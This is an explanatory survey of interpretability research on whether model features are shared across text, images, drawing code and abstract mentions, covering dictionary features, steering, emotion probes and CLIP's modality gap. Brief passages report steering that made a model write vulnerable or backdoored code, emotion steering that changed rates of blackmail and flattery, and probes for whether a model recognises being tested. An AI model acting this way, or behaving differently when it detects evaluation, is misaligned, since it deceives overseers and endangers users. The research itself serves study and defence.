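$$(p_1, \ldots, p_n, e_1, \ldots, e_m)$$

From there on, every layer processes visual tokens and word tokens the same way, although visual tokens do not come from a fixed vocabulary. An image typically becomes several hundred visual tokens.

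During training, the model learns to predict captions and answers about images. The loss counts only errors in the text, so nothing directly requires the visual tokens for a picture of a bridge to resemble the word "bridge". Some researchers train only the connector and freeze the encoder and the language model. The language model then can't develop new features for images, so the connector has to convert image content into a form the model can already use. In other systems, including the open LLaVA family, training also changes the language model.

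The encoder determines whether the model can read words in an image. Krojer and colleagues took images of written text and found the text representations most similar to each visual token. With a CLIP encoder, the best matches were exactly the words in the image. With DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, they were generic words such as "screenshot". A vision-language model with a CLIP encoder can therefore receive a word in a photograph in nearly the same form as the word in text, so it may still confuse reading a word with seeing the thing it names.

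### A dictionary that had never seen an image

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on its activity for text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature still fired on photographs of the bridge. The other three features they examined closely, for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, also fired on images that matched their labels.

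The researchers also started from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and looked for the features that responded most strongly. Many of these fired on almost any image, so the researchers discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of those left, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded most strongly. The next two respond to descriptions of places in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers, and the fourth responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

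About 12 million features in this dictionary fired at least once in the researchers' text sample, so the bridge feature is very unlikely to have ranked first by chance. But the need for a filter shows that the photograph produced considerably different activity from a text about the bridge.

The result would be weaker if the dictionary had been trained on both images and text. A dictionary has a limited number of entries. If the model represents the bridge along one direction in text and a somewhat different one in images, training on both might produce a single entry that lies between the two and fires on either, because this gives a lower training loss than leaving one of them out. The shared feature would then partly be a product of the dictionary. A dictionary trained only on text can't adapt to images, so when one of its features fires on a photograph, the model's activity must already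 point along a direction that text uses.

Training only on text also has a disadvantage, which is that the dictionary has no entries for content that the model represents only in images. It can reveal something shared, but it can't show how much of an image's content is shared. (A jointly trained dictionary can also err in the opposite direction, by giving one concept separate features for images and text.)

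Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, and say that these features are not representative of the dictionary. They don't report how often features miss relevant images, such as the share of landmark features that fail to fire on photographs of their landmarks. The results show that some features respond to both text and images, but not how common or dependable such features are.

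### Where image features meet text features

Researchers can test open models more systematically. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 2B through a single linear layer, the only part they trained. Because the language model did not change, they could use existing dictionaries trained on text to examine its visual tokens in all 26 layers. The resulting system answered 40% of the questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, compared with 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose training also changed the language model.

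At each layer, the researchers measured how accurately the dictionary could rebuild the activity of the visual tokens and how many features it needed. They also tested whether the features' labels fitted the image. After removing features that fired on more than 5% of images or more than 0.5% of the text data, they asked GPT-4o whether the label of any of the three strongest remaining features strongly matched something in the image. All three measures levelled off around layer 18. The researchers conclude that visual tokens do not match the model's language features in earlier layers but come to match them in the middle to late layers.

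The label test was lenient because it required only one of three labels to match something in the picture. The researchers compared the results with those for text versions of the same content, but they did not pair the labels with the wrong images, which would have shown how often matches occur by chance.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, in a post that they describe as work in progress, show what such features look like. They applied a text-trained dictionary for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 features, to a LLaVA model built on that language model. They used 100 pictures from each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. After removing features that appeared too often across the whole set, they listed the ones that most pictures in a category had in common. The table gives the label of the top feature at each layer, with the number of pictures it appeared in:

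| Layer | Pictures of dolphins | Pictures of clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | The book title *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

For the pictures of dolphins, the feature labels were unrelated to the pictures in the early layers but fit them well from layer 10. At layer 12, a feature labelled as responding to cloud computing appeared for 89 of the 100 pictures of clouds. In another dictionary for the same layer, trained on the chat version of the model, the top feature was for the word "cloud" in various contexts.

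A feature for clouds in the sky should not respond to server infrastructure. The pictures may have led the model to the word "cloud", which then activated features for its other meanings. Or the label could be too narrow, and the feature responds to the word in any sense. In both cases, the picture and the text share a word, not just a meaning. This is the reverse of the typographic attack, where a written word led to an object. It would help to test pictures of things with ambiguous names, such as bats or cranes, in models trained mainly on different languages, because a word's extra meanings depend on the language.

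Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to name a picture's category from its active features. The classifier came close to the vision encoder's own score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the features preserve information about the picture, but it does not show that they keep the meaning they have in text, because a classifier can learn that a "cloud computing" feature indicates a picture of a cloud.

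### Evidence for earlier alignment

Two later studies conflict with the claim that images and text come together only in the middle and late layers. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with text representations collected by running about 3 million image captions through each language model. For each token, GPT-5 judged whether any of the five most similar words fitted the token's image patch or something elsewhere in the image. Across 15 models and all the layers they examined, 68% of visual tokens had a fitting word, compared with only 24% when they read the same tokens with the logit lens.

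In the nine models that the researchers built with frozen components, the figure was between 60% and 85% at nearly every layer, starting with the input. Three of these models used DINOv2, so the match with language did not depend on an encoder trained on captions. But the connector was trained on captions in every model. The researchers also acknowledge that their collection of captions may influence the judgments, and that they did not test whether these matches affect what the model writes.

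Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in the earliest layers were more similar to text from the middle of the model, often layer 8 or 16, than to text in the same layer. By the middle layers, the representations of words already include information from their context. This may explain why Venhoff and colleagues found alignment so late, since they trained a separate dictionary on text at each layer. If a visual token at layer 1 already resembles text at layer 8, the dictionary for layer 1 would not detect its content, even though that content is available in a form that the model uses for language. Applying a middle-layer dictionary to early visual tokens would test this explanation.

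In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) created images to match Gemma 3 4B's activity on words. They took the model's activity on a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, to isolate what is distinctive about that word. Starting from a plain grey image, they repeatedly changed the pixels to make the model's activity for the image point in the same direction. If another model recognised Jupiter in the result, the direction for the word must have contained information about what the planet looks like.

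An image produced this way can match a direction through meaningless pixel patterns that exploit quirks specific to the model. To make such patterns less likely, the researchers built each image from components at several resolutions and repeatedly shifted it and added noise. They tested more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. They then used GPT-5, which had no role in producing the images, to label what each one showed.

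When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1. The hint matters most for the seasons, because there are only four and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 recognised only animals reliably.

The experiment shows that an image can match a word's direction at layer 1 and look like the thing the word names. It does not show that ordinary photographs closely match that direction, and Venhoff and colleagues measured ordinary photographs. The models also differ, since Google trained Gemma 3's language model on images, while Venhoff and colleagues kept theirs frozen. Fewer images were recognisable in the middle layers, but Wybitul and colleagues point out that their search may simply have failed to find recognisable ones.

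The layer at which alignment appears depends partly on what researchers compare. They first see it in late layers when they use dictionaries trained on each layer's text, but see it from the start when they search across text from all layers. Optimised images show that some alignment exists at layer 1 for some concepts.

### Whether the model uses the match

A match between visual tokens and text matters less if it appears only after the model has extracted the relevant information from the image. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, studied how such matches vary across layers in LLaVA-NeXT 7B. They trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features at five layers, using text and image tokens from 1.2 million captioned images. Human raters described what a sample of the features responded to in text and, separately, in images. The researchers called a feature multimodal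 if its two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose in later layers, though the researchers describe the text and image representations as "quite disjoint" overall.

The dictionaries were trained on both kinds of input, so the increase in the share of multimodal features might partly reflect single features standing in for several similar directions. The share of multimodal neurons also rose, which is reassuring because neurons are part of the model and do not depend on a dictionary.

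The researchers also steered the model. They computed the average difference in activity between images of two kinds of object and added it to the visual tokens of a new image. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing the main object. Steering worked best in early and middle layers, but directions computed from the names of the objects worked no better than random ones.

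When Rajaram and colleagues set all visual tokens to zero after layer 12, the quality of the model's descriptions hardly changed, which suggests the model had already moved the information it needed to the text tokens. Visual tokens come to resemble text in later layers, when they have little effect on the output. If the model has already moved the information by then, many of the multimodal features found at visual tokens in late layers play little part in describing the image.

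The researchers scored the descriptions for coherence, so a fluent description of the wrong scene could score well. This weakens the evidence for the timing, and checking whether the descriptions still fitted the images would be a better test. Work by Krojer and colleagues suggests another reason why the text directions failed. One of the two methods took the direction from text at the same layer as the visual tokens, which would be the wrong layer if early visual tokens resemble text from later layers.

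Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report more overlap between text and images in LLaVA 1.5. They trained a dictionary on a middle layer while the model described pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared the features active when the model answered a text-only question such as "What is a clock?" with those active when it described a picture of a clock in response to a request that didn't name the class. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the most active 1% of features were the same in both cases.

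However, the researchers took the features for the second situation from the model's written description, so both sides of the comparison are text about clocks. The overlap shows that a picture can lead the model to write with the same features it uses when answering a question, but not that those features fire on the picture itself. The researchers call the result qualitative and give no overlap for mismatched classes, such as a definition of a clock and a picture of a dog. Unrelated sentences share many features in Karne's measurements, so some overlap would occur anyway.

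### Eyes in keyboard art and drawing code

A model can also receive a picture as text. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, while SVG is a code format that describes a drawing as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. In both cases, the model receives ordinary text tokens and has to work out from the characters or coordinates what the drawing shows, without a vision encoder that has already learned to recognise faces.

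In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied such drawings in Anthropic models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using dictionaries trained on a middle layer. They had Claude produce smiley faces in both formats and removed all comments and descriptions that might identify the face or its parts. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fired on the eyes in both drawings and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. Other features responded to mouths and ears, or to whole animals such as dogs and cats.

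The eyes feature responded to symbols for eyes only when earlier text had drawn part of a head or face. In the ASCII face, each eye is an @ sign. The feature did not respond to an @ on its own, but a single underscore and a forehead made of slashes before it were enough to activate the feature. In the SVG drawing, the feature responded to the small circles for the eyes only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing, the feature stopped responding, even though the complete face followed and the SVG version had a yellow fill.

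The researchers then examined an SVG drawing of a dog with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found features for many parts of its body. The features for eyes, mouth and nose also fired on the ASCII face. Four lines of code drew the circles that made up the dog's eyes. When the researchers moved one of these circles to the top of the file, before the torso, the eyes feature fired less on it but still fired on the other three. The feature also responded to the ears and nose. Once the code had described something like an animal, several round shapes activated the feature to some degree, but the eyes activated it most strongly.

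The mouth feature misfired in a similar way. In the original file, it fired most strongly on the left curve of the two that form the mouth. It also fired briefly at the start of the code for the tail, another curve, but stopped as soon as the coordinates began. When the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the feature fired most strongly on the dog's collar, a red rectangle with rounded corners, and stayed active through the code for the bell.

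Tarng and colleagues do not know whether the collar's shape and colour or its closeness to the eyes caused this. The two explanations are hard to separate because the collar was near the eyes both in the code and in the picture. One could change the collar's colour and shape without moving its line of code, then restore them and move only the line.

A person's drawing of a dog produced the opposite error. No nose feature fired when the code placed the circle for the nose before the eyes, but one did when the researchers moved that line after the eyes. Reordering shapes in SVG changes only which one lies on top where they overlap, so in this case whether the feature fired depended on the order of the code, which has little to do with what the drawing shows.

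The study is an informal update without measurements of sensitivity or specificity, and the researchers do not say how many features or drawings they tried. The eyes feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was sensitive to the number of characters in each line, the colour of the circles and the size of the SVG image. Yet the researchers describe the features in both models as quite resilient to changes in colour or radius. Without numbers, it is unclear how large a change the features tolerate.

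### Features that detect and features that draw

The researchers next tested whether features found in prose could change a drawing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model, the version before training as an assistant, the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar one. Without steering, the model drew nearly the same face, with a slightly lower smile. They then steered the model with features they had found from their activity on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats.

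Negative steering with a feature that promotes the word "smile" turned the smile into a frown in both the SVG and ASCII drawings. At about half that strength, the mouth became a straight line. A feature that promotes "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and one that promotes "wrinkles" added wrinkles. The drawings otherwise kept the bold colours and round shapes of the original.

A list of strings explains these results less well than it explains why the eyes feature fires. A frown in SVG is drawn with coordinates, so a feature that could only make the word "smile" more likely would not bend a curve downwards. Later layers must be able to use the same direction to choose both words in prose and numbers in drawing code.

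The features that were best at changing drawings differed from those that were best at recognising them. Tarng and colleagues distinguish perceptual features, which fire on tokens that depict or mention a concept, from what they call motor neurons, which promote words for the concept. Motor neurons worked better for steering. In the ASCII face, for example, a motor neuron that promotes "smile" fired just before the mouth, where the model could predict what came next.

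The features shown most clearly to respond to the same thing in different forms are only partly the same as those shown most clearly to produce it. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar division between attention heads that stay the same across formats and heads that drive the answer. A model may use several features for "smile", some for recognising one and some for producing one. Showing that each feature works in several forms does not show how the features are connected. The researchers have not yet traced which computations lead from characters and coordinates to these features.

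### Does needing context count against a concept?

We should expect some sensitivity to context in a feature that tracks eyes, because an @ sign is usually part of an email address, and a small black circle could be a button, a wheel or a full stop. If the eyes feature fired on every @, it would be detecting the character rather than eyes. The feature needs a face around the symbol, just as a reader needs context, such as a sentence about a river crossing, to know that the Korean word *dari* means "bridge".

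The order of the code can also keep the feature from activating, because a language model's activity at a token can depend only on that token and those before it. When the nose comes first, nothing up to that point shows that the circle will be a nose, and someone hearing the code read aloud would not recognise it at once either. This failure therefore differs from that of the "mice" feature, which did not respond to a Cyrillic sentence even after the model had processed it in full.

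But that person could go back and reinterpret the circle after hearing about the eyes. Tarng and colleagues looked at activity on the tokens that define each shape, so their results do not show whether the model also reinterprets earlier shapes. One could test this by asking the model at the end of the code which shape is the nose, and checking whether the nose feature fires there. If it fired for every order of the shapes, the model would represent the finished drawing consistently, and only its initial reading of each shape would depend on the order. Otherwise, the dependence on order would be evidence against a concept that is independent of form.

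The collar is more troubling, because by then the model had enough information to identify an animal, and the feature still fired on the wrong part. A single error of this kind could come from a concept that the model applies too readily, just as people who see faces in clouds still have the concept of a face. It could also come from a feature that does something simpler, such as responding to any plausible shape that appears where a mouth usually comes in drawings of faces.

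Drawings with unusual layouts could distinguish between these possibilities, such as a face with the mouth above the eyes, or a portrait whose code lists the hat, shirt and mouth in random order. A feature for mouths should eventually respond to the mouth in these drawings, while a feature for the expected next part should follow the usual order. The test would need many drawings, with similar shapes that are not mouths as controls, because the collar raises doubt about whether the feature is specific to mouths.

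## Literal instances and abstract mentions of a concept

Some features fire both on an example of something and on text about it. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds both to code with security holes and to abstract discussion of them. They count this as a kind of generality, alongside firing in several languages and on images.

Using the same feature for examples and mentions of a concept differs from using the same feature across translations, because an example and a mention do not mean the same thing. Translating a sentence about a bridge into Korean should leave its content features unchanged. A vulnerable program and an essay on vulnerabilities share a subject, but an attacker can exploit only the program, and a model that treated the two alike would make mistakes. The shared feature alone does not show whether the thing is present, as when CLIP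 took an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod.

A concept can also be present without being named. Buggy code rarely contains the word "bug", and a story can make a character's grief obvious without using the word "grief". Such examples allow a stricter test of whether a feature responds to the concept or only to its name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature lacked this test because its Wikipedia sentences all named the bridge.

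### The code error feature

Templeton and colleagues looked for complex features in programming, where one can say precisely whether something is correct. They began with a short Python function that should add two numbers called "left" and "right" but misspells the second as "rihgt" in the line that does the addition. One feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary fired almost continuously once the misspelling appeared. Many labels would fit this result, so the researchers varied the input:

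| Input | Feature fires? | Label that the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python |
| "Rihgt" in walking directions written in English | No | Typos in general, or the string "rihgt" |
| Division by zero | Yes | Misspelled names in code |
| A call that asks for a message to be repeated −1 times | Yes | Code that makes Python report an error |

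The last row rules out more than the researchers claim. They present the call as an example of invalid input, but Python would run this function without an error and print nothing. The feature also fired on code in the training data that writes past the end of an array, passes text where a function expects a number, or asserts that 1 equals 2.

The feature might still respond to anything unexpected in code. One could test this with a correct but unusual line, or with a function that misspells "right" as "rihgt" throughout, so that it looks wrong but still works. The English test is also a single example, and it replaces a programming session with a request to a chatbot, so it changes more than the role of the typo.

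Steering further narrows what the feature could represent. When the researchers gave the model correct code and set the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model made up an error message claiming that Python cannot add two integers. A feature for surprise would not explain why the model produced an error message in particular. When they gave it the buggy code and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model gave 3, the answer the function would have returned without the bug.

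Both results could also come from a feature that only changes how likely an error message is to come next. A variation on the second experiment counts against this explanation. When the prompt ended with the marker for a new line of code, the same negative setting made the model rewrite the function with the spelling corrected. The model would not need to fix the code just to make an error message less likely. But the researchers warn that this behaviour depends on the details of the prompt.

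Each of these tests could have proved the label wrong, so they are more convincing than a list of top examples. They do not measure how many errors the feature misses, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that other features represent other kinds of error. The tests show that the model groups very different errors together. But none of them uses prose about bugs, so they do not show that the model represents an error and a discussion of errors in the same way.

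A feature for addition passed an even stricter test. It fired on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplied them. The researchers then defined one function that adds and another that multiplies, and had "bar" call one of the two. The feature fired on "bar" only when "bar" called the function that adds. The two versions differ only in the first letter of the called function's name, so the feature can't depend on which words or symbols the code contains. Setting the feature to five times its maximum made the model treat a multiplication as an addition. The model answered 3 for 1 times 2 and explained that the function returns a sum.

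### Vulnerabilities and backdoors

Two other features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to a wider mix of inputs. One fires on security vulnerabilities in code and on pictures of people getting past security measures. The other fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

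Steering with either feature changes the code the model writes. With the vulnerability feature set to five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserves one byte too few for a piece of text and never releases the memory. Without steering, it reserved and released the memory correctly. With the backdoor feature amplified, the model wrote a program that opens a network port and sends user input to it, with variable names such as "socket_backdoor".

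The pictures suggest that "backdoor" is too narrow a label. A hidden camera and a software backdoor have little in common except that someone has concealed them to get at information. The feature may represent that broader idea, or it may respond to anything related to spying and computer security. Testing it on a picture of an openly mounted security camera, or on an article about choosing passwords, would help show which.

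Evidence for the vulnerability feature is stronger on this point. Templeton and colleagues found it by training a simple classifier on feature activity to tell secure code from vulnerable code. Both kinds of code are about the same things, so a feature for the subject of security would have helped the classifier little. The program the model wrote under steering is further evidence, because it contains a vulnerability without mentioning one. A feature for the subject might instead have made the model write more careful code or add comments about safety.

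The researchers also caution against drawing strong conclusions from such features, because knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying. If a feature fires equally on vulnerable code and on a lecture about vulnerabilities, its activation alone cannot show that a model is writing vulnerable code.

### Emotions that a story does not name

Emotions lend themselves to this kind of test because a situation can imply them without any word for them. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes how they found a direction for each emotion. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The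 prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and events. The direction for emotion $e$ is a difference between two averages:

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_e$ is the model's average activity on stories about that emotion, and $\bar{a}_{\text{other}}$ is its average activity on stories about all the other emotions. The researchers then removed the main directions along which the model's activity varies in neutral dialogues.

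These directions predicted which emotion a character was feeling, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour, including how often it used blackmail or flattered the user. The Anthropic researchers interpret each direction as the broad concept of an emotion. Representing a character's fear does not mean that the model itself is afraid. The researchers also warn that the directions may be biased towards stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion.

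Barenholtz argues that banning an emotion's name from a story still leaves many of the words associated with that emotion. In one Anthropic example about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. Words for such events often occur near the word "desperate" in other texts, so a model could associate the story with desperation without working out what the man feels.

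Barenholtz used static word vectors to measure how well vocabulary alone can identify a story's emotion. Each word has one fixed vector, which summarises the words that tend to occur near it. A story's vector is the average over its words, which ignores word order and so cannot represent who did what to whom. Because the Anthropic stories were not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same prompt. On new topics, the word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Directions built only from the vectors for the emotion words identified it for 28% to 33%.

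These figures show only that success on such stories would not rule out Claude relying on vocabulary. Barenholtz notes that word vectors can't explain the steering results. They also can't explain the results from the Anthropic study's graded scenarios, which vary a single quantity and keep the wording almost constant. For example, increasing only the number of hours a child has been missing would make a scene more frightening but barely affect its average word vector.

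### Matched scenes

Another approach is to compare each emotional scene with a neutral one that shares most of its content. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that each imply one of eight emotions without using any emotion words, and a neutral counterpart for each. In one such pair, from Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a father goes through the papers for his daughter's college fund. In the rage version, the account is empty and his brother has signed six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the balance has grown and the account shows six automatic deposits.

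Keeman trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activity, on six open models from the Llama and Gemma families. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a text of the right kind above one of the wrong kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whether a scene was emotional scored between 0.999 and 1, and reached their peak within the first 38% of the layers. When Keeman tested one on 24 detailed but unemotional narratives, it classified none as emotional, so the probes were not just detecting vivid writing.

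Probes that identified which emotion was present did slightly worse. They scored almost exactly 1 on ordinary texts containing emotion words. On the scenes without such words, they scored 0.93 to 0.95 in the models with 1 billion parameters and 0.98 to 0.99 in the larger ones.

Keeman's most direct test of invariance was whether probes transfer between texts with emotion words and scenes without them. A probe trained on the texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes, and a probe trained on the scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts. Named and unnamed emotions must therefore share some of their representation, but they do not share all of it, because in four of the six models, activity clustered more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed.

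The transfer supports Keeman's conclusion that the models do not just spot keywords, but the matched scenes still differ in vocabulary. For example, the father's bank account shows withdrawals in one version and deposits in the other. In *AIPsy-Affect*, which extends the set to 480 texts, a simple tool that scores individual words told emotional scenes from neutral ones better than chance. Keeman traces this to words for events, such as "death" and "withdrawal", and found no emotion words among them. Barenholtz's argument is about these words, so running the static word vectors on Keeman's pairs would show how much of the probes' success the vectors explain.

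The texts with emotion words are also instances, since they describe someone who has the emotion. A dictionary entry for "grief" or an essay on its stages would mention the emotion without describing anyone who has it. Including such texts would show whether the same direction responds to both a grieving character and grief as a subject.

### Features labelled for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove labels that other researchers had treated as evidence of something abstract. Many studies find "reasoning features" by comparing a dictionary's activity on worked solutions to problems with its activity on other text. Ma and colleagues did the same for six open models, using general web text for comparison. They ranked the features by

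$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

where $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are a feature's average activity on reasoning and non-reasoning text, and $s$ is the typical spread within each group. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

Worked solutions also contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let". The researchers therefore took the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into web text with no reasoning. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

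The range includes effects as small as 0.2 times the typical spread. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the largest effect, which makes the lowest category easier to reach. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, at least 0.8 times the typical spread. By this stricter count, a few words strongly activate many supposed reasoning features, though not a majority of them in every model.

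Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to run a harder test on the features that passed the word test. Given examples of what activated a feature, Gemini proposed an explanation of what the feature responded to. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that it kept its meaning but should no longer activate the feature. The researchers analysed 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

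The standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind of failure, and such a search might succeed against many useful features. In Karne's experiments, features with content labels missed 7% to 15% of ordinary English rewordings, even though these weren't designed to make the features fail. Running Gemini's search on the code error feature or the Golden Gate Bridge feature would help show how strict the standard is. The false alarms are more serious than the misses, because each had to activate the feature to at least half its maximum on real reasoning.

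Ma and colleagues suggest that the training of sparse autoencoders favours cues such as the word "wait" over reasoning itself. The same argument can take many forms while the word stays the same, so an autoencoder that must use few features needs fewer of them to capture the word than to capture the reasoning. They support this with a mathematical analysis of a simplified case. Their conclusion applies only to single features chosen by comparing two kinds of text, so models may still represent reasoning across many features at once.

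### A probe that followed the format

Probes can make the same mistake. Researchers have trained them to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as a request from a real user. This matters because a model that can tell the difference might behave better when tested than in normal use. Devbunova (2026) points out in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that the tests in such studies usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while the users' requests are conversational.

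Devbunova separated purpose from format by having another model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions, and by taking conversational prompts from a dialogue test. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests:

| Training of the probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, conversational | User request, conversational | User request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
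| Formal tests against casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Both purposes in both formats | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The output of the probe with the usual training tracked the format of the requests almost perfectly and did not track their purpose. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formal language was not the cause.

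Devbunova reads the second row as a sign that a probe can learn purpose once it can't infer it from format, but the probe could have learned to recognise one dataset and one model's style without representing purpose. It saw examples from all four groups in training, all the conversational tests come from one dataset, and a single model rewrote all the requests that are in benchmark format. Trying the probe on conversational tests from a dataset it had never seen would help to show what it learned.

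### Concept or topic

These failures suggest that features that fire on both instances and mentions may simply track a topic. Vulnerable code, an essay on vulnerabilities and a picture of someone picking a lock all relate to security. A feature for that topic would fire on all of them, but it could not distinguish a safe program from an unsafe one. It would be more abstract than a feature for a word, because it would respond to the subject in very different forms, but it would still represent less than its label implies.

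Adding more kinds of mention and instance does not help, because they would all share the topic. The informative inputs stay on the topic but leave the concept out. If $C$ stands for the presence of the concept and $T$ for the topic, the quantity to measure is

$$P(\text{fires} \mid C, T) - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{not } C, T)$$

A pure topic feature would give a difference near zero, while a concept feature should give a large one. For a feature that responds to both instances and mentions, researchers need to measure the difference separately for each. They could compare vulnerable code with secure code that does the same job, then compare an essay on vulnerabilities with one on encryption. If the difference were large for the code but near zero for the essays, the feature would be detecting the concept in code but only the general subject in prose.

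The reverse comparison keeps the concept the same and changes the topic. Keeman's larger set does this by placing each emotion in six kinds of situation, including inheritance, medical failure and professional misconduct. Without this variety, researchers could mistake a feature that responds to financial betrayal for one that responds to rage.

Comparison texts also don't always control for a topic's vocabulary. Barenholtz re-examined a study by Tagliabue and colleagues (2026), who report a direction for pain in 25 open models. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from controls with a score of 0.85 to 0.88, not far below the models' 0.91 to 1. They also rated injuries described as painless well below painful ones, so that distinction doesn't require understanding the sentence. They were much worse at distinguishing pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), whereas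 the direction separated the two in every language model. Simple averages of word vectors can't account for this advantage, though Barenholtz considers a richer form of word association a possible explanation for such advantages.

Removing features is a check that does not depend on which comparison texts are chosen. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and Los Angeles were among the five whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento". Removing them had little effect when the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, though that question concerned the same player. A model can therefore use a feature because a question requires its content, not just because the topic comes up. The researchers admit that they picked a favourable example. The same check on the vulnerability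 feature would compare the effect of removing it when the model judges whether a program is safe and when it counts the program's lines.

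## How the dictionary can create or hide a shared feature

Counts of shared features and misses depend on the dictionary as well as on the model. If a model represents baseball along slightly different directions in pictures and in text, one autoencoder might cover both with a single feature, while another might use a separate feature for each. Two researchers using different autoencoders could then disagree about whether the same model has a shared feature for baseball.

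Researchers have examined this problem most closely in models like CLIP, where the two surface forms are images and text.

### The modality gap

CLIP turns a whole picture or caption into a single vector, its embedding. Training brings each picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, but the image embeddings still lie in one narrow cone of the space and the text embeddings in another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. On average, a picture's embedding is closer to another picture's than to a caption's.

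Training can leave such a gap in place because it depends on comparisons. Let $x$ be the embedding of a picture and $y$ that of a caption, and suppose one adds the same vector $g$ to every caption. The picture's score with a caption becomes

$$x \cdot (y + g) = x \cdot y + x \cdot g$$

The extra term is the same for every caption, so the ranking of captions for that picture does not change. If $g$ is also at right angles to all the differences between pictures, the ranking of pictures for a caption stays the same too. (CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so this is only approximate.) A gap of this kind has little effect on how well the model matches pictures and captions, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the two networks represent different concepts.

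### Features that fire for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on both kinds of embedding from CLIP and three other models. They gave each feature a modality score, the fraction of its activity that comes from images:

$$M_i = \frac{\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

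Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activity on each kind of input. A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one that is equally active on both scores 0.5. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. The pattern was stronger when the researchers gave more weight to the most active features. This modality split means that a picture of a surfboard and a caption about one mostly activate different features.

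The split does not have to come from the embeddings. The researchers tested how well each feature's direction separates images from text. Many directions separated the two very well, particularly those of the most active features, but a substantial number did little better than guessing. So some features fire almost only on text even though their direction hardly distinguishes text from images.

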